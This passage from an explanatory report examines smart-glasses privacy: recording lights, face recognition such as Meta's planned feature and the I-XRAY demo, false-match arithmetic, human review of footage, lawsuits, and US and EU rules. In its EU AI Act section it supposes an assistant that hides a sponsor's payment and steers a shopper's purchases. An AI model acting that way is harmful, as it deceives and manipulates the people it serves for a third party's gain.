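A survey can show that people think a light is easy to overlook, but not how often they overlook it. None of the studies described here placed unsuspecting people near glasses with the light on and counted how many noticed. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a diary study of wearers, which cannot provide a detection rate for bystanders.

The same limit applies to research on people who are distracted, facing away or unable to see well. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, had eight people with relevant knowledge invent new signals for headsets and glasses. Seven students then rated five designs in imagined scenes, such as filling in a bank form beside someone who is recording. The students gave purely visual signals low ratings for distracted bystanders, and in private situations they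 preferred combinations of light, sound and phone alerts.

The team calculated that it needed 28 raters, but only seven took part, and nobody tried a working device. The conclusion is still plausible, because a blind person cannot see a recording light. Izadi told CNN that Google's glasses could alert a visually impaired wearer when someone nearby has a recording light on. That would help only blind people who own such glasses and are facing the light.

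An organisation can run its own test of whether bystanders can tell that they are being recorded. Suppose a museum wants to lend visitors camera glasses that answer questions about the exhibits. It could recruit people for a study of the exhibition and have a guide wearing the glasses talk to each of them for a minute, with the recording light on for a randomly chosen half. Afterwards, the museum would ask participants whether they thought the glasses had been recording, explain the test, and delete any footage.

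The comparison with the light off is necessary because some people will suspect that any glasses are recording. If 30% say yes with the light on and 20% say yes with it off, only about one person in ten learned of the recording from the light. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for paid steering. The museum should run separate trials in a bright entrance hall and with blind visitors, since an average could hide a complete failure in either case.

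### What a light does not reveal

Even a bystander who notices the light learns only that the wearer is capturing something. The light does not show whether the wearer is streaming the video or storing it, whether an AI is analysing it, or whether software is trying to identify the people in it.

An unlit recording light is just as ambiguous as a lit one, because on Meta's newer glasses the light stays off when the camera serves AI features. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every request, and that bystanders care most about pictures the wearer keeps. Meta says it protects bystanders during AI requests by steps such as "removing key identifiable information", but doesn't specify what it removes. On the first Ray-Ban Meta, from 2023, the light comes on whenever the camera is used, so the light can work differently on two similar pairs.

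Meta's concern about overuse is reasonable for a single question about a menu, but less convincing for long sessions. In one of Meta's own examples, a shopper talks to the assistant while walking along the aisles, and anyone in those aisles could pass in front of an active camera with no light to warn them.

Colours could distinguish these uses. The ring that Wang and colleagues tested was white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming. But a later example in the paper uses red for livestreaming, which suggests that such codes could easily differ between brands. Bystanders could learn a colour code only if all makers used the same one.

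Knowing more may not help someone who cannot act on it. One of Wang and colleagues' participants asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" Juston Payne, who manages products at Google, told CNN that phone alerts could leave people wondering what they were meant to do. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center added that a person may not feel safe confronting a stranger, and a worker may not want to confront a boss.

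### Comparing the alternatives

The table sets out who has to do the work under each option.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter light | Makers, and bystanders who must watch for it | Sunlight, distraction, blindness, tampering |
| Sound | Wearers, who disturb others | Noise, headphones, deafness |
| Physical shutter | Wearers, who must open and close it | Hard to see from a distance, and the microphones stay on |
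| Automatic blurring | Makers, and wearers who lose battery life and detail | Missed faces, while voices and clothing remain |
| Radio opt-out signal | Bystanders, who need a phone or transmitter | Glasses that ignore the signal |
| Camera-free glasses | Wearers, who lose visual help | Microphones can still record |
| No-recording zone | Whoever maps the zone, and wearers inside it | Inaccurate location, workarounds |

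Shutters deserve more attention than they get. Meta, Samsung and Google have all relied on lights, but Bukhari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people strongly preferred a physical cover because they could see that the camera was blocked. An open shutter would not show whether the camera was recording, but a closed one would assure bystanders that the camera could not see them, which an unlit light cannot do.

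*Negative FaceBlurring* (2014) describes a system for blurring unknown bystanders, tested on about 9,000 pictures from Google Glass. In a newer method, the wearer frames the relevant part of the scene with their hands, and the AI model receives only that part. According to *VueBuds* (2026), a paper on earbuds with cameras, this cut privacy leaks such as bystanders' faces by 70.6% without making the answers worse. Almost three in ten leaks would still remain, and a blind wearer may find the framing difficult.

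Blurring everyone by default requires the least effort from bystanders, but they cannot see that it is happening, so it does little to reassure them. Blurring could also stop the assistant from telling a blind wearer whether the person opposite is smiling. In saved videos, software would have to distinguish the subject from passers-by. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study could record only four ten-minute videos on one charge and expected live blurring to reduce that further.

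**Radio signals** can alert bystanders to smart glasses or tell the glasses not to record. Some apps already warn phone users of smart glasses nearby, but the glasses may not be recording, and in a crowd the alerts could become constant. Opt-out signals protect people only if makers agree to obey them, and they leave out people without a phone. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes defences that bystanders have improvised, not all of which work.

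Glasses without a camera can't covertly record video, but they can still covertly record sound. One partial solution is to record only while the wearer is speaking. *MeMic* (Zulfikar, Pierce and Maes, 2024) presents a wearable recorder that does this and lights up while recording. Twelve people wore it, and 168 others (150 according to Gao and colleagues) judged the idea in an online study. The online participants reported significantly fewer social fears about it than about continuous recording, and less concern about privacy.

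The online study measured acceptance but did not test whether people noticed the recording. Participants considered three possible forms and preferred a pendant to glasses. An assistant that records only its wearer cannot translate or caption what the other person says, and it may still record both people if they talk at once.

**No-recording zones** suit places where a recording does serious harm and few people need the camera. Wang and colleagues' participants noted that satellite positioning cannot distinguish between floors, so a zone meant for a changing room could also cover the café above it. Payne told CNN that wearers could get around such limits, and that using location data raises its own privacy concerns. Without the camera, a blind person may need help finding a locker in the changing room, so staff should be available to assist.

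The museum has an advantage over a shop or a street because it owns the glasses. It could choose a model on which it can switch off saving and streaming, so that visitors could only make requests to the assistant. The light might then stay off, so the museum could use brightly coloured frames and explain them on signs and in a spoken announcement at the entrance. Staff could collect the glasses before visitors enter the toilets.

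Before opening, the museum should also test the redaction on staff who have agreed to be photographed. They can stand at different distances, in profile and in dim light, while the supplier shows the exact pictures that the model receives. Asking the assistant whether it can see a face is not enough, because it could be wrong. If the supplier cannot show those pictures, the museum should assume that images of other visitors' faces are sent outside the building.

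## Deciding whether the glasses may recognise faces

Google plans to hide bystanders' faces from its assistant, but some wearers want glasses that recognise faces. Such glasses could tell a blind person who else is in a meeting.

Suppose a company with 300 staff employs a blind person who asks for such glasses. The company has to decide whether the glasses may recognise anyone, and whose faces they may store.

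### How glasses would put a name to a face

Recognition takes five steps:

1. The software detects a face in the camera picture.
2. It crops the picture to the face and usually straightens it.
3. A model turns the face into a faceprint, a string of numbers. Training makes two faceprints of the same person similar and those of different people less so.
4. The software compares the new faceprint with those in a gallery, which is a stored collection of faceprints with names attached.
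5. If the best match scores above a set threshold, the assistant announces the name. Otherwise it reports no match.

A low threshold produces more false matches, so the employee might greet a visitor by a colleague's name. A high threshold produces more missed matches, where the glasses give no name for a colleague standing in front of the employee.

The gallery determines whom the glasses can name. If it holds only the wearer's contacts, the glasses cannot name a stranger except by mistake. If it holds everyone on a social network, they can name people the wearer has never met, and if they search the open web, they can name almost anyone with a photo online. The first three steps are the same in each case, so a buyer needs to know who is in the gallery and who can add to it.

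### The I-XRAY demonstration

In 2024, two Harvard students built I-XRAY, which combined the Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes, a commercial service that finds pictures of a face on the web. They used it to identify strangers on the Boston subway and released a video that spread widely. With some further tools, the system found a person's name, phone number and home address from their face, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*.

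The students said they wanted to highlight privacy risks. Biometric Update's *Harvard duo behind facial recognition glasses launching always on speech recording* reports that PimEyes argued the students had given malicious people a blueprint. Meta pointed to the recording light on its glasses.

A video of successful identifications shows that glasses without built-in face recognition can still supply the pictures for it. Leaving the function out therefore makes identification less convenient but does not prevent it. The video does not show how often the system failed or named the wrong person.

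### Meta's NameTag

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical and ethical concerns. In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add it as soon as that year, under the internal name "Name Tag". The article, republished by the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), describes two groups of people the glasses might recognise: those the wearer is connected to on a Meta platform, and strangers with public accounts on a service such as Instagram. The feature would not let wearers look up just anyone.

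An internal Meta document from May 2025 proposed offering face recognition first at a conference for blind people, then to the general public. It also predicted that a "dynamic political environment" would keep likely critics busy with other concerns. Meta said publicly that it was "still thinking through options".

In early June 2026, WIRED reported finding code for the feature in the glasses' companion phone app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. According to Horne's summary of the report, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), the app contained three AI models that would detect faces, crop them and turn them into faceprints to compare with others on the phone. Core parts had been in the app since January. A version from May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

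The face recognition feature did not appear to be switched on. Meta described the code as "merely evidence" that it was exploring such features and said it was not building a central face database. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the code and confirmed the findings. It also found that an update on 5 June, a day after the report, had removed the models, the databases for storing faceprints and the code for "Person recognized" alerts.

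The code was inactive, which is compatible with Meta's claim that it had made no final decision, but putting working parts on millions of phones goes well beyond considering options. EFF describes the code as a way to identify strangers, though by Horne's description the app could name a stranger only if that person's faceprint had reached the phone. A later update could still have filled the gallery of faceprints from another source without changing the three models.

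In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring facial recognition for its glasses. He described a gallery encrypted on the wearer's device and limited to people the wearer had met in person. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) treats his confirmation as proof that Meta's angry denials in June were untrue. That is partly unfair, because Meta had also told WIRED at the time of the denials that it was exploring the technology.

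Meta next addressed privacy by adding glasses without cameras to its range in September, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). Meta does not appear to have added face recognition to its glasses by early December 2026, but it has not ruled it out. It has filed a patent for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses*, but companies patent many things they never sell.

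### The case for recognition

Bosworth said that the most common request from blind users is to know who is in the room, meaning people they already know. Veterans with traumatic brain injuries made a similar request, because they struggle to remember who someone is and how they know them. This is a company's account of its own customers, but others support it. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, told the *New York Times* that he would welcome the glasses at the group's conference. Mike Buckley, who runs Be My Eyes, called the function "so important and powerful for this group of humans".

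People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see faces but have trouble recognising them. A reader with a severe form, commenting on Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses*, describes losing a well-paid consulting job after failing to recognise clients and coworkers outside the office. The commenter compares recognition software to artificial limbs and screen readers, which society does not withhold just because most people can manage without them. One anonymous comment can't show how common such losses are, but it illustrates why "just ask their name" may not be enough, since a client may take offence before the person can ask.

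### The case against it

The main objection to face recognition is that it would identify people who are usually anonymous in public, even though anyone can see them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) warned US regulators that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. Identifying someone at a clinic reveals something about their health. EPIC also expects more stalking, harassment and publishing of private details, and wants regulators to keep the feature off the market.

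More than 70 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked Meta to abandon the plan. According to Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations*, they believe product design cannot remove the danger.

In a letter described by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley object that a wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day and that bystanders would have no practical way to consent. They also fear that the glasses would extend government surveillance, since federal agencies already use face recognition on protesters. They asked Meta whether it would share results with the police or the Department of Homeland Security. The senators accept, however, that recognition may benefit blind people.

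The Department of Homeland Security may not need Meta's help. *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, from Senator Merkley's office, concerns the department's plan for its own biometric glasses. Rules for consumer products might not stop that plan, but widespread consumer use could make such glasses seem normal.

Not all disabled people support Meta's plan. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that Meta used accessibility as a "Trojan horse". In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026) acknowledges that some blind people already use apps that recognise faces, but points out that naming anyone with a public account goes much further. Disabled people are also more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, so face recognition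 could put them at greater risk even though they might gain the most from it.

In much of this dispute, the two sides are talking about different products. The blind users Bosworth describes want to know which of their friends are present, while EPIC's worst examples involve naming strangers. A small gallery would seem to satisfy both sides if it works as promised.

### What an opt-in gallery leaves unsolved

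Even if all 300 members of staff agree to join the gallery, the glasses still have to process the faces of couriers, customers and children in the street who have not agreed. To find that someone isn't in the gallery, the software must detect their face, compute a faceprint and compare it with those in the gallery.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a comparison that finds no match does little harm. If the phone deletes the visitor's faceprint within a second, nobody learns the visitor's name, and the wearer has less information than a saved photo would provide. This is a good argument for a small gallery, but the visitor cannot check that the faceprint was deleted. The company could test this by having volunteers who are not in the gallery walk past the glasses, then asking an independent tester to look for their faceprints on the phone and in any data the phone sent.

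Scanning only on request would reduce the number of people affected. A wearer who asks "Who is in front of me?" at a meeting might have four faces scanned, whereas glasses that run all day would also scan the people the wearer passes on a commute. The *New York Times* article describes recognition as a key feature for Meta's "super sensing" prototype, which would run all day.

A gallery of contacts may also include people who never consented to being in it. In Bosworth's description, people could be added by introducing themselves, or the wearer could say, "okay, this is David, remember this person." David may not know he has been added. An abusive former partner could store someone's face this way and get an alert whenever that person walks past. Real consent would require David to confirm the entry, for example on his own phone, and to be able to delete it later.

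### How many false matches to expect

The size of the gallery also affects how often the glasses name the wrong person:

False matches per day = faces seen × faces stored × false-match rate

If the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, and the employee passes 500 people a day who are not in the gallery, a gallery of 10,000 faces produces 500 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 false matches a day. A gallery of 300 faces produces 0.15 a day, or about one a week. The table shows how the daily number changes with the assumed false-match rate.

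| False-match rate | 300 stored faces | 10,000 stored faces | 1 million stored faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.015 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.15 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 |

One face can produce several false matches in a large gallery, so these are not always separate announcements.

Suppose the employee also meets 20 colleagues a day and the glasses recognise 18 of them. With 300 stored faces, over 99% of the names the employee hears are correct. With 10,000, the employee hears 18 correct names and 5 false ones, so more than one in five is wrong. The employee might then discuss something confidential with the wrong person. The glasses should therefore say "This may be Priya", and the employee should wait for Priya to answer before saying anything private.

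If errors are independent and equally likely in every comparison, as the calculation assumes, the chance of at least one false match in a day is about 14% with 300 stored faces and over 99% with 10,000. Real errors tend to cluster. A colleague's sister may be mistaken for the colleague every time she visits, and glasses that photograph her repeatedly make many more comparisons. Even if the average rate is still one in a million comparisons, clustered errors fall repeatedly on the same few people.

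The rate is the weakest assumption. Nobody seems to have published one for glasses used on people who are moving or turned away. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face-recognition software, but much of that work uses visa portraits, police mugshots and similar photos, in which people mostly face the camera, so the results are a poor guide to how well the software would recognise someone walking through a dim corridor. Blur and awkward angles often make two pictures of the same person look less alike, so the employee might first notice that the glasses fail to recognise colleagues. If the supplier lowered the threshold for a match to fix this, false matches would rise.

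A small trial cannot establish a false-match rate as low as one in a million. If 200 volunteers walk past and none matches any of the 300 stored faces, the company has made 60,000 comparisons without an error. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in 20,000, or 7.5 false matches a day. To support a rate of one in a million, the company would need about 3 million independent comparisons without an error, which would take 10,000 volunteers. The company should ask the supplier for that evidence, based on pictures taken through the glasses, and use its own trial to measure how often the glasses fail to recognise colleagues.

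### Four choices and the evidence for each

| Choice | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| No recognition | Other methods tell the wearer who is present about as well, or the supplier cannot show what happens to strangers' faces |
| Contacts who consented | Each person confirms and can delete their entry, unmatched faceprints disappear at once, and error rates are low in real use |
| Accessibility use only | Users with a relevant disability gain much more than other methods give them, and the limit on who can use the function holds |
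| Open search | A benefit that no smaller gallery can provide, a working way for strangers to refuse, and proof that stalkers cannot use it |

**No recognition** is the sensible starting point because the alternatives to scanning faces are easy to try. Colleagues can say their names when they enter or speak. Those who agree could let their phones signal that they are nearby, although a phone left on a desk would mislead the employee, and the signal may not show who is speaking. The company could try these methods for two weeks and ask the employee to record each time a method fails.

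**A gallery of consenting contacts** is reasonable if those failures matter and the supplier can provide the evidence in the table. Staff may find it hard to refuse an employer, so somebody other than their manager should ask for their consent, and the company should not record their reasons for refusing. The employee wearing the glasses would then have to accept that they sometimes give no name, whether because the person is a stranger, the system missed a match or a colleague declined.

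**Limiting recognition to accessibility use** restricts who can use the function, but not whose faces the glasses scan. It works best combined with a gallery of people who have consented to be recognised. The company knows why its employee needs the function, whereas a maker selling to the public would have to ask for medical proof or trust what customers claim. The limit may also be temporary. Meta planned internally to offer the function first at a conference for blind people and then to everyone, and Bosworth recommended it to a sighted journalist for remembering people at parties. An approval based on the needs of blind users should therefore end if the maker opens the function to everyone.

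**Open search** is by far the hardest to justify. Better accuracy would reduce misidentifications but make the tool more useful to a stalker, who needs only one correct match. Letting strangers opt out would help only those who know the search exists, and the service might need to keep their faceprints to exclude them. A blind employee who wants to know which colleagues are in the room does not need open search.

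The company could therefore try spoken names first. If biometric privacy law permits, it could then allow face recognition on request, using a gallery of consenting colleagues that stays on the employee's phone. It should delete people's faceprints when they leave the company, and repeat the tests after any update that affects recognition or who can add a face.

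## Handling the recordings and following the rules on use

The company with the face gallery can delete a former colleague's faceprint if the faceprint never left the phone. It has much less control over pictures and sound sent to the glasses maker's servers, where strangers may review them and the maker may use them to train its AI. The law also limits what the wearer may record.

### Where a recording goes

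A wearer might film a child's birthday party, then ask the assistant how to cut the cake. The video normally moves from the glasses to the wearer's phone and stays there unless the wearer backs it up or shares it. The assistant sends the question to the glasses maker's servers with a picture of the cake, which also shows any guests in view.

The maker of the glasses may keep the picture sent with a wearer's question, show it to human reviewers or use it for training. Reviewers label what a picture contains or check the assistant's answer, and a model can learn from their work. If the wearer deletes the question, the maker may delete its copy, but it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

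| Recording | Where it goes | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or video saved on Meta's glasses | The phone | Delete it, or keep it out of backups |
| Picture sent to Meta AI with a question | Meta, whose contractors may review it | Avoid questions that use the camera |
| Spoken request to Meta AI | Meta, generally for up to a year | Delete it, or turn off the wake phrase |
| Question to Gemini on Samsung and Google's glasses | The wearer's Gemini history, which Google says does not store the images | Delete the entry |

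Meta's glasses have no off switch for the recording light. Meta also told owners in April 2025 that they could no longer opt out of having recordings of their spoken requests stored, though they could delete the recordings.

Accounts differ on whether wearers can avoid human review. *Meta's Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (WeeTracker, 2026) relays a claim that users cannot disable the AI feature that collects the data. According to Fortune (2026), review follows when a user opts into sharing data for training. The two accounts may use "sharing" in different senses. LexisNexis reports that Meta's policy provides for human review of footage that customers share with Meta AI, and asking about a picture is one way to share it. Wearers therefore have reason to assume that a stranger could see any picture they send with a question.

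### The reviewers in Kenya and the lawsuits

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation of these reviewers in late February 2026. They had interviewed workers at Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta. Besides the intimate videos and bank details mentioned earlier, the workers described footage of people undressing and using the toilet. Business Standard (2026) reports that one worker doubted these people knew the glasses were recording.

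The glasses can take a picture by mistake. UploadVR explains that an update let wearers ask "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" without first telling the assistant to look. This made the assistant more natural to use but also made an unwanted picture far more likely when the glasses misheard the wake phrase. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. If one in 100 of those took one unintended picture a week, that would be 10,000 pictures a day.

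The workers' accounts are good evidence that reviewers saw private material, but they don't show what share of requests contained it. Meta's terms had warned that it would review interactions with its AI in some cases. Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Changing contractors does not in itself reduce the number of people who see private pictures, since another company can do the same work.

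Several groups have sued Meta in the United States:

- Buyers brought a federal class action arguing that the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you" was misleading because Meta allowed human review. On 1 September 2026 the plaintiffs added a class of bystanders, as Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims That Its AI Glasses Violated the*, reports.
- More than 70 people who bought the glasses or appeared in recordings sued over the exposure of intimate images to workers, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026).
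- A 230-page complaint combines wiretapping claims with claims that the product is defective (Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*).
- A user alleged in October that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the wake phrase, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

Meta may find the bystanders' claims the hardest to answer, because the bystanders never accepted its terms of use. All of these claims remain allegations, since the coverage through October describes complaints but no rulings. A regulator has also contacted Meta about the workers' accounts, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Australia's investigation of the HeyCyan app concerns a different maker.

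An organisation that buys glasses can avoid some of this uncertainty through its contract, which should state how long the supplier keeps each kind of recording, who may review it and in which country, whether it may be used to train a model, and how quickly deletion takes effect. The buyer can partly check deletion by asking the assistant about a card with an invented word on it, deleting the request, and then asking the supplier for a copy of all the data in the account. If the word is in that copy, deletion has failed, but even if it is missing, the recording could still exist in a backup or a training set.

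### Which new rules are in force

General laws on recording, personal data and consumer protection already apply to glasses. A few newer measures target glasses or other wearable recorders, and the table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Act 965 | Telling people that glasses are recording a conversation | In force since 1 August 2026 |
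| California SB 1130 | Consent in private areas of businesses, and a recording signal | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| Pennsylvania H.B. 2603 | A recording light, and limits on identifying people | Not law; cleared a House committee in October |
| Utah HB 42 | Smart glasses in schools | Enacted in 2026 |
| New York court rule | Recording eyewear in state courts | In force since 20 July 2026 |

### May the wearer record?

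In the United States, the legality of a recording depends mainly on its audio. Federal law generally lets someone record a conversation they are part of, and most states follow the same rule. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. In California, a first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both.

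A wearer who films two strangers talking at the next table is not part of their conversation. Recording their words can therefore be illegal even in a state that requires only one participant's consent, if the strangers could reasonably expect privacy. Silent video in a public street is usually legal, but filming someone undressing is not. Such filming is also illegal in Britain, where a man pleaded guilty to voyeurism after secretly recording sex through smart glasses. Workplace Privacy Report describes the case as the country's first criminal prosecution involving smart glasses.

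Louisiana has added a notice requirement specific to glasses. The original bill would have required everyone's consent instead, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of 'manfluencers' leads Louisiana to propose update to its in-person recording* (2026). LegiScan's *LA HB410* (2026) reports that the final version became law without the governor's signature.

Under the new law, a person who uses glasses to video and record or transcribe a direct conversation must specifically notify everyone taking part, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026). A man who approaches a woman in the street to film their conversation would have to tell her that he is recording. If he doesn't, she can sue, but she must prove that the recording caused her actual damage.

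The exceptions are broad and include public meetings, emergencies, evidence for legal proceedings, conversations in the wearer's own home, and background capture in public places. Unlike the exception for the home, those for the wearer's workplace and vehicle mention recordings and transcriptions but not videos. An employer in Louisiana should ask a lawyer whether that difference matters. The digest lists no exception for disability, so a deaf wearer whose glasses film and caption a conversation should probably tell the other person.

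European data protection law applies a different test. It does not cover the wearer if the recording is a purely personal or household activity, so someone can film a family dinner without preparing a privacy notice. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street. That camera was fixed and recorded continuously, so the ruling does not settle whether a short holiday clip is exempt, but glasses that record all day are more like the camera than the clip. Posting a recording publicly also tends to take it outside the exemption.

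Once outside, the wearer may become a "controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. *Would you want to know if someone was recording you right now?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, raises this possibility but gives no firm answer. A controller must have a legal basis for recording, inform people, and deal with requests for copies or deletion. The household exemption never covers an employer's use of glasses or the maker's own use of the pictures.

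### May the glasses identify people?

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest American laws on collecting faceprints. Before collecting one, a private organisation or person must explain in writing why they want it and how long they will keep it, and get the other person's written release. Someone whose rights are violated can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person count as one violation.

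Those sums add up quickly when glasses scan strangers. If a court awarded damages for negligence to 500 passers-by, the total would be $500,000, even though none of them was in the gallery. A company in Illinois therefore needs legal advice before it allows even a small gallery of consenting colleagues.

Past settlements show the legal risk of analysing faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about face recognition in users' photos, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims under that state's law. The beauty brand Charlotte Tilbury settled a 2022 Illinois case about a virtual make-up tool that mapped customers' faces, while denying wrongdoing. LexisNexis cites a lawyer's argument that the same theory could apply to AI glasses. The make-up tool did not identify anyone, so a maker of glasses cannot assume that analysing faces without identifying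 them is legally safe.

In Europe, faceprints used to identify someone are a specially protected category of data. Explicit consent is the most likely legal basis for using them in glasses, but strangers in the street cannot realistically give it.

### May the assistant manipulate?

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025, but only when several conditions are met together:

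1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose an assistant hides a cereal company's payment and persuades the shopper to buy a bar that costs 50 cents more. The first three conditions may be met, but losing 50 cents is hardly significant harm. If the same method persuaded someone to take out a ruinous loan, the ban would be much more likely to apply. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

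A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. It could protect a blind shopper whose assistant deliberately leaves out safer products, but perhaps not one who slightly overpays. Ordinary consumer law is more useful for small losses, because EU rules on unfair commercial practices and US rules on deceptive practices can apply to undisclosed advertising without proof of serious injury.

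### Must there be a light?

No US state appears to require a recording signal on smart glasses yet, although California came close. SB 1130 would have required wearable recorders sold in the state from 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have banned disabling the signal, and recording people without their explicit consent in parts of shops and offices where they could reasonably expect privacy. The bill passed the Assembly 57 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 10 in its final vote there, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026).

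Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but vetoed the bill. He objected that it could cover smartwatches and that it duplicated existing protections (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*).

Newsom was right about the watches, because the bill defined a wearable recording device as almost anything worn on the body that can record or transmit sound or video, with exceptions for ordinary headphones and a few other devices. His argument about duplication is weaker. California already restricts recording private conversations, but the laws he cited do not require makers to fit a light. In its analysis *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had found significant gaps in existing protections.

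The bill also had a gap, because it did not count temporary processing as capture if nobody stored the sound or video or sent it to another person. Glasses that analysed a stranger on the device and then discarded the picture might therefore have needed no light. Meta's reported "super sensing" prototype might have been exempt if it worked that way. Executives planned to leave its light off, and one option under discussion was to keep only metadata rather than images, according to The Next Web's *Smart glasses are having a privacy reckoning, and Meta is caught in*.

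Pennsylvania's H.B. 2603 would require glasses to show a visual signal whenever they record video or audio, and require retailers to tell buyers about the state's recording laws, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. The version that cleared a House committee in October would also stop devices from using a nonuser's biometric data to identify that person. Its exact wording on consent would matter to a blind employee whose colleagues had agreed to be recognised.

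The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and the legislative session ended on 30 November. Bills that fail to pass have to start again next year (The Express, *As Pennsylvania's legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised*, 2026). Buyers in Pennsylvania cannot assume that the light is already compulsory.

### Courts, schools and venues

A venue can ban glasses that are otherwise legal. New York's state courts ban all eyewear that can record sound or video, including prescription frames, for lawyers and staff as well as visitors. Anyone who arrives wearing such glasses has to hand them to a court officer, so a person who cannot see without them needs to bring an ordinary pair. Courts in Philadelphia, Hawaii and Wisconsin have also restricted the glasses, and some cruise lines ban them from public areas.

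LexisNexis found bills in at least ten states, and most of them concern schools, as Utah's new law does. Schools have good reasons to restrict the glasses, since wearers can use them to secretly film children and answer exam questions. But a pupil with low vision may use them to read the board, so schools should decide in advance how to handle requests for exceptions.

In England and Wales, recording sound in court without permission can already be contempt of court. Someone could also use smart glasses to coach a witness. In a High Court case, a witness denied an allegation of being coached this way while giving evidence. Coaching needs only a speaker or a display, so a rule against cameras would not prevent it. Courts should ban any undisclosed device that can communicate with a witness, including camera-free glasses and earbuds.

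Other British venues, such as theatres and gyms, can generally require visitors to switch off the glasses as a condition of entry. They must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, so a theatre might let a blind visitor use the assistant in the foyer and offer a live audio description during the play.

### The case against bans

The most serious objection to a ban is that it takes help away from disabled people. Meta gives free glasses to blind veterans in the United States, and a veteran who uses them to read signs may depend on them most in an unfamiliar building. Stephenson Harwood warns that a blanket ban at work could expose an employer to disability discrimination claims in some countries.

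SB 1130 tried to solve this by exempting assistive technology used for daily living or a disability-related need. In *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argues that the exemption is unclear for consumer glasses that also have ordinary uses. The same pair of glasses can be used to read a menu or film a stranger. The institute also objects that the bill would have punished recording with glasses but not identical recording with a phone.

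The second, practical objection is that guards cannot easily tell the glasses from ordinary eyewear, so honest visitors hand theirs over while a determined visitor walks in wearing a pair. Telling them apart will get harder as the glasses become smaller.

Both objections are good reasons to keep bans narrow, but neither justifies having no rules. An exemption can depend on use, so that a blind visitor may ask for a description but not save or post a video. Even if some offenders go unnoticed, a rule lets honest people know what to do and gives staff grounds to remove anyone they catch, as a cinema's ban on filming does. Glasses are harder to notice than phones, which weakens the comparison between them. A full ban is easiest to defend in changing rooms and courts, where one recording can do great harm and staff can help visitors in other ways.

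### An example: a one-page policy for an office

Suppose an accountancy firm with 120 staff in Chicago has no rule on glasses. The bystander claims against Meta are one reason to write one, as Human Resources Director's *New Meta smart glasses class action gives employers a reason to write* (2026) argues. The firm might adopt this policy:

1. Staff and visitors switch off glasses that have a camera or microphone while they are in the office, unless rule 3 applies.
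2. People who need such glasses to see may keep them on, switched off and with the camera covered. Staff must have an ordinary pair within 60 days, and the firm will pay for basic lenses.
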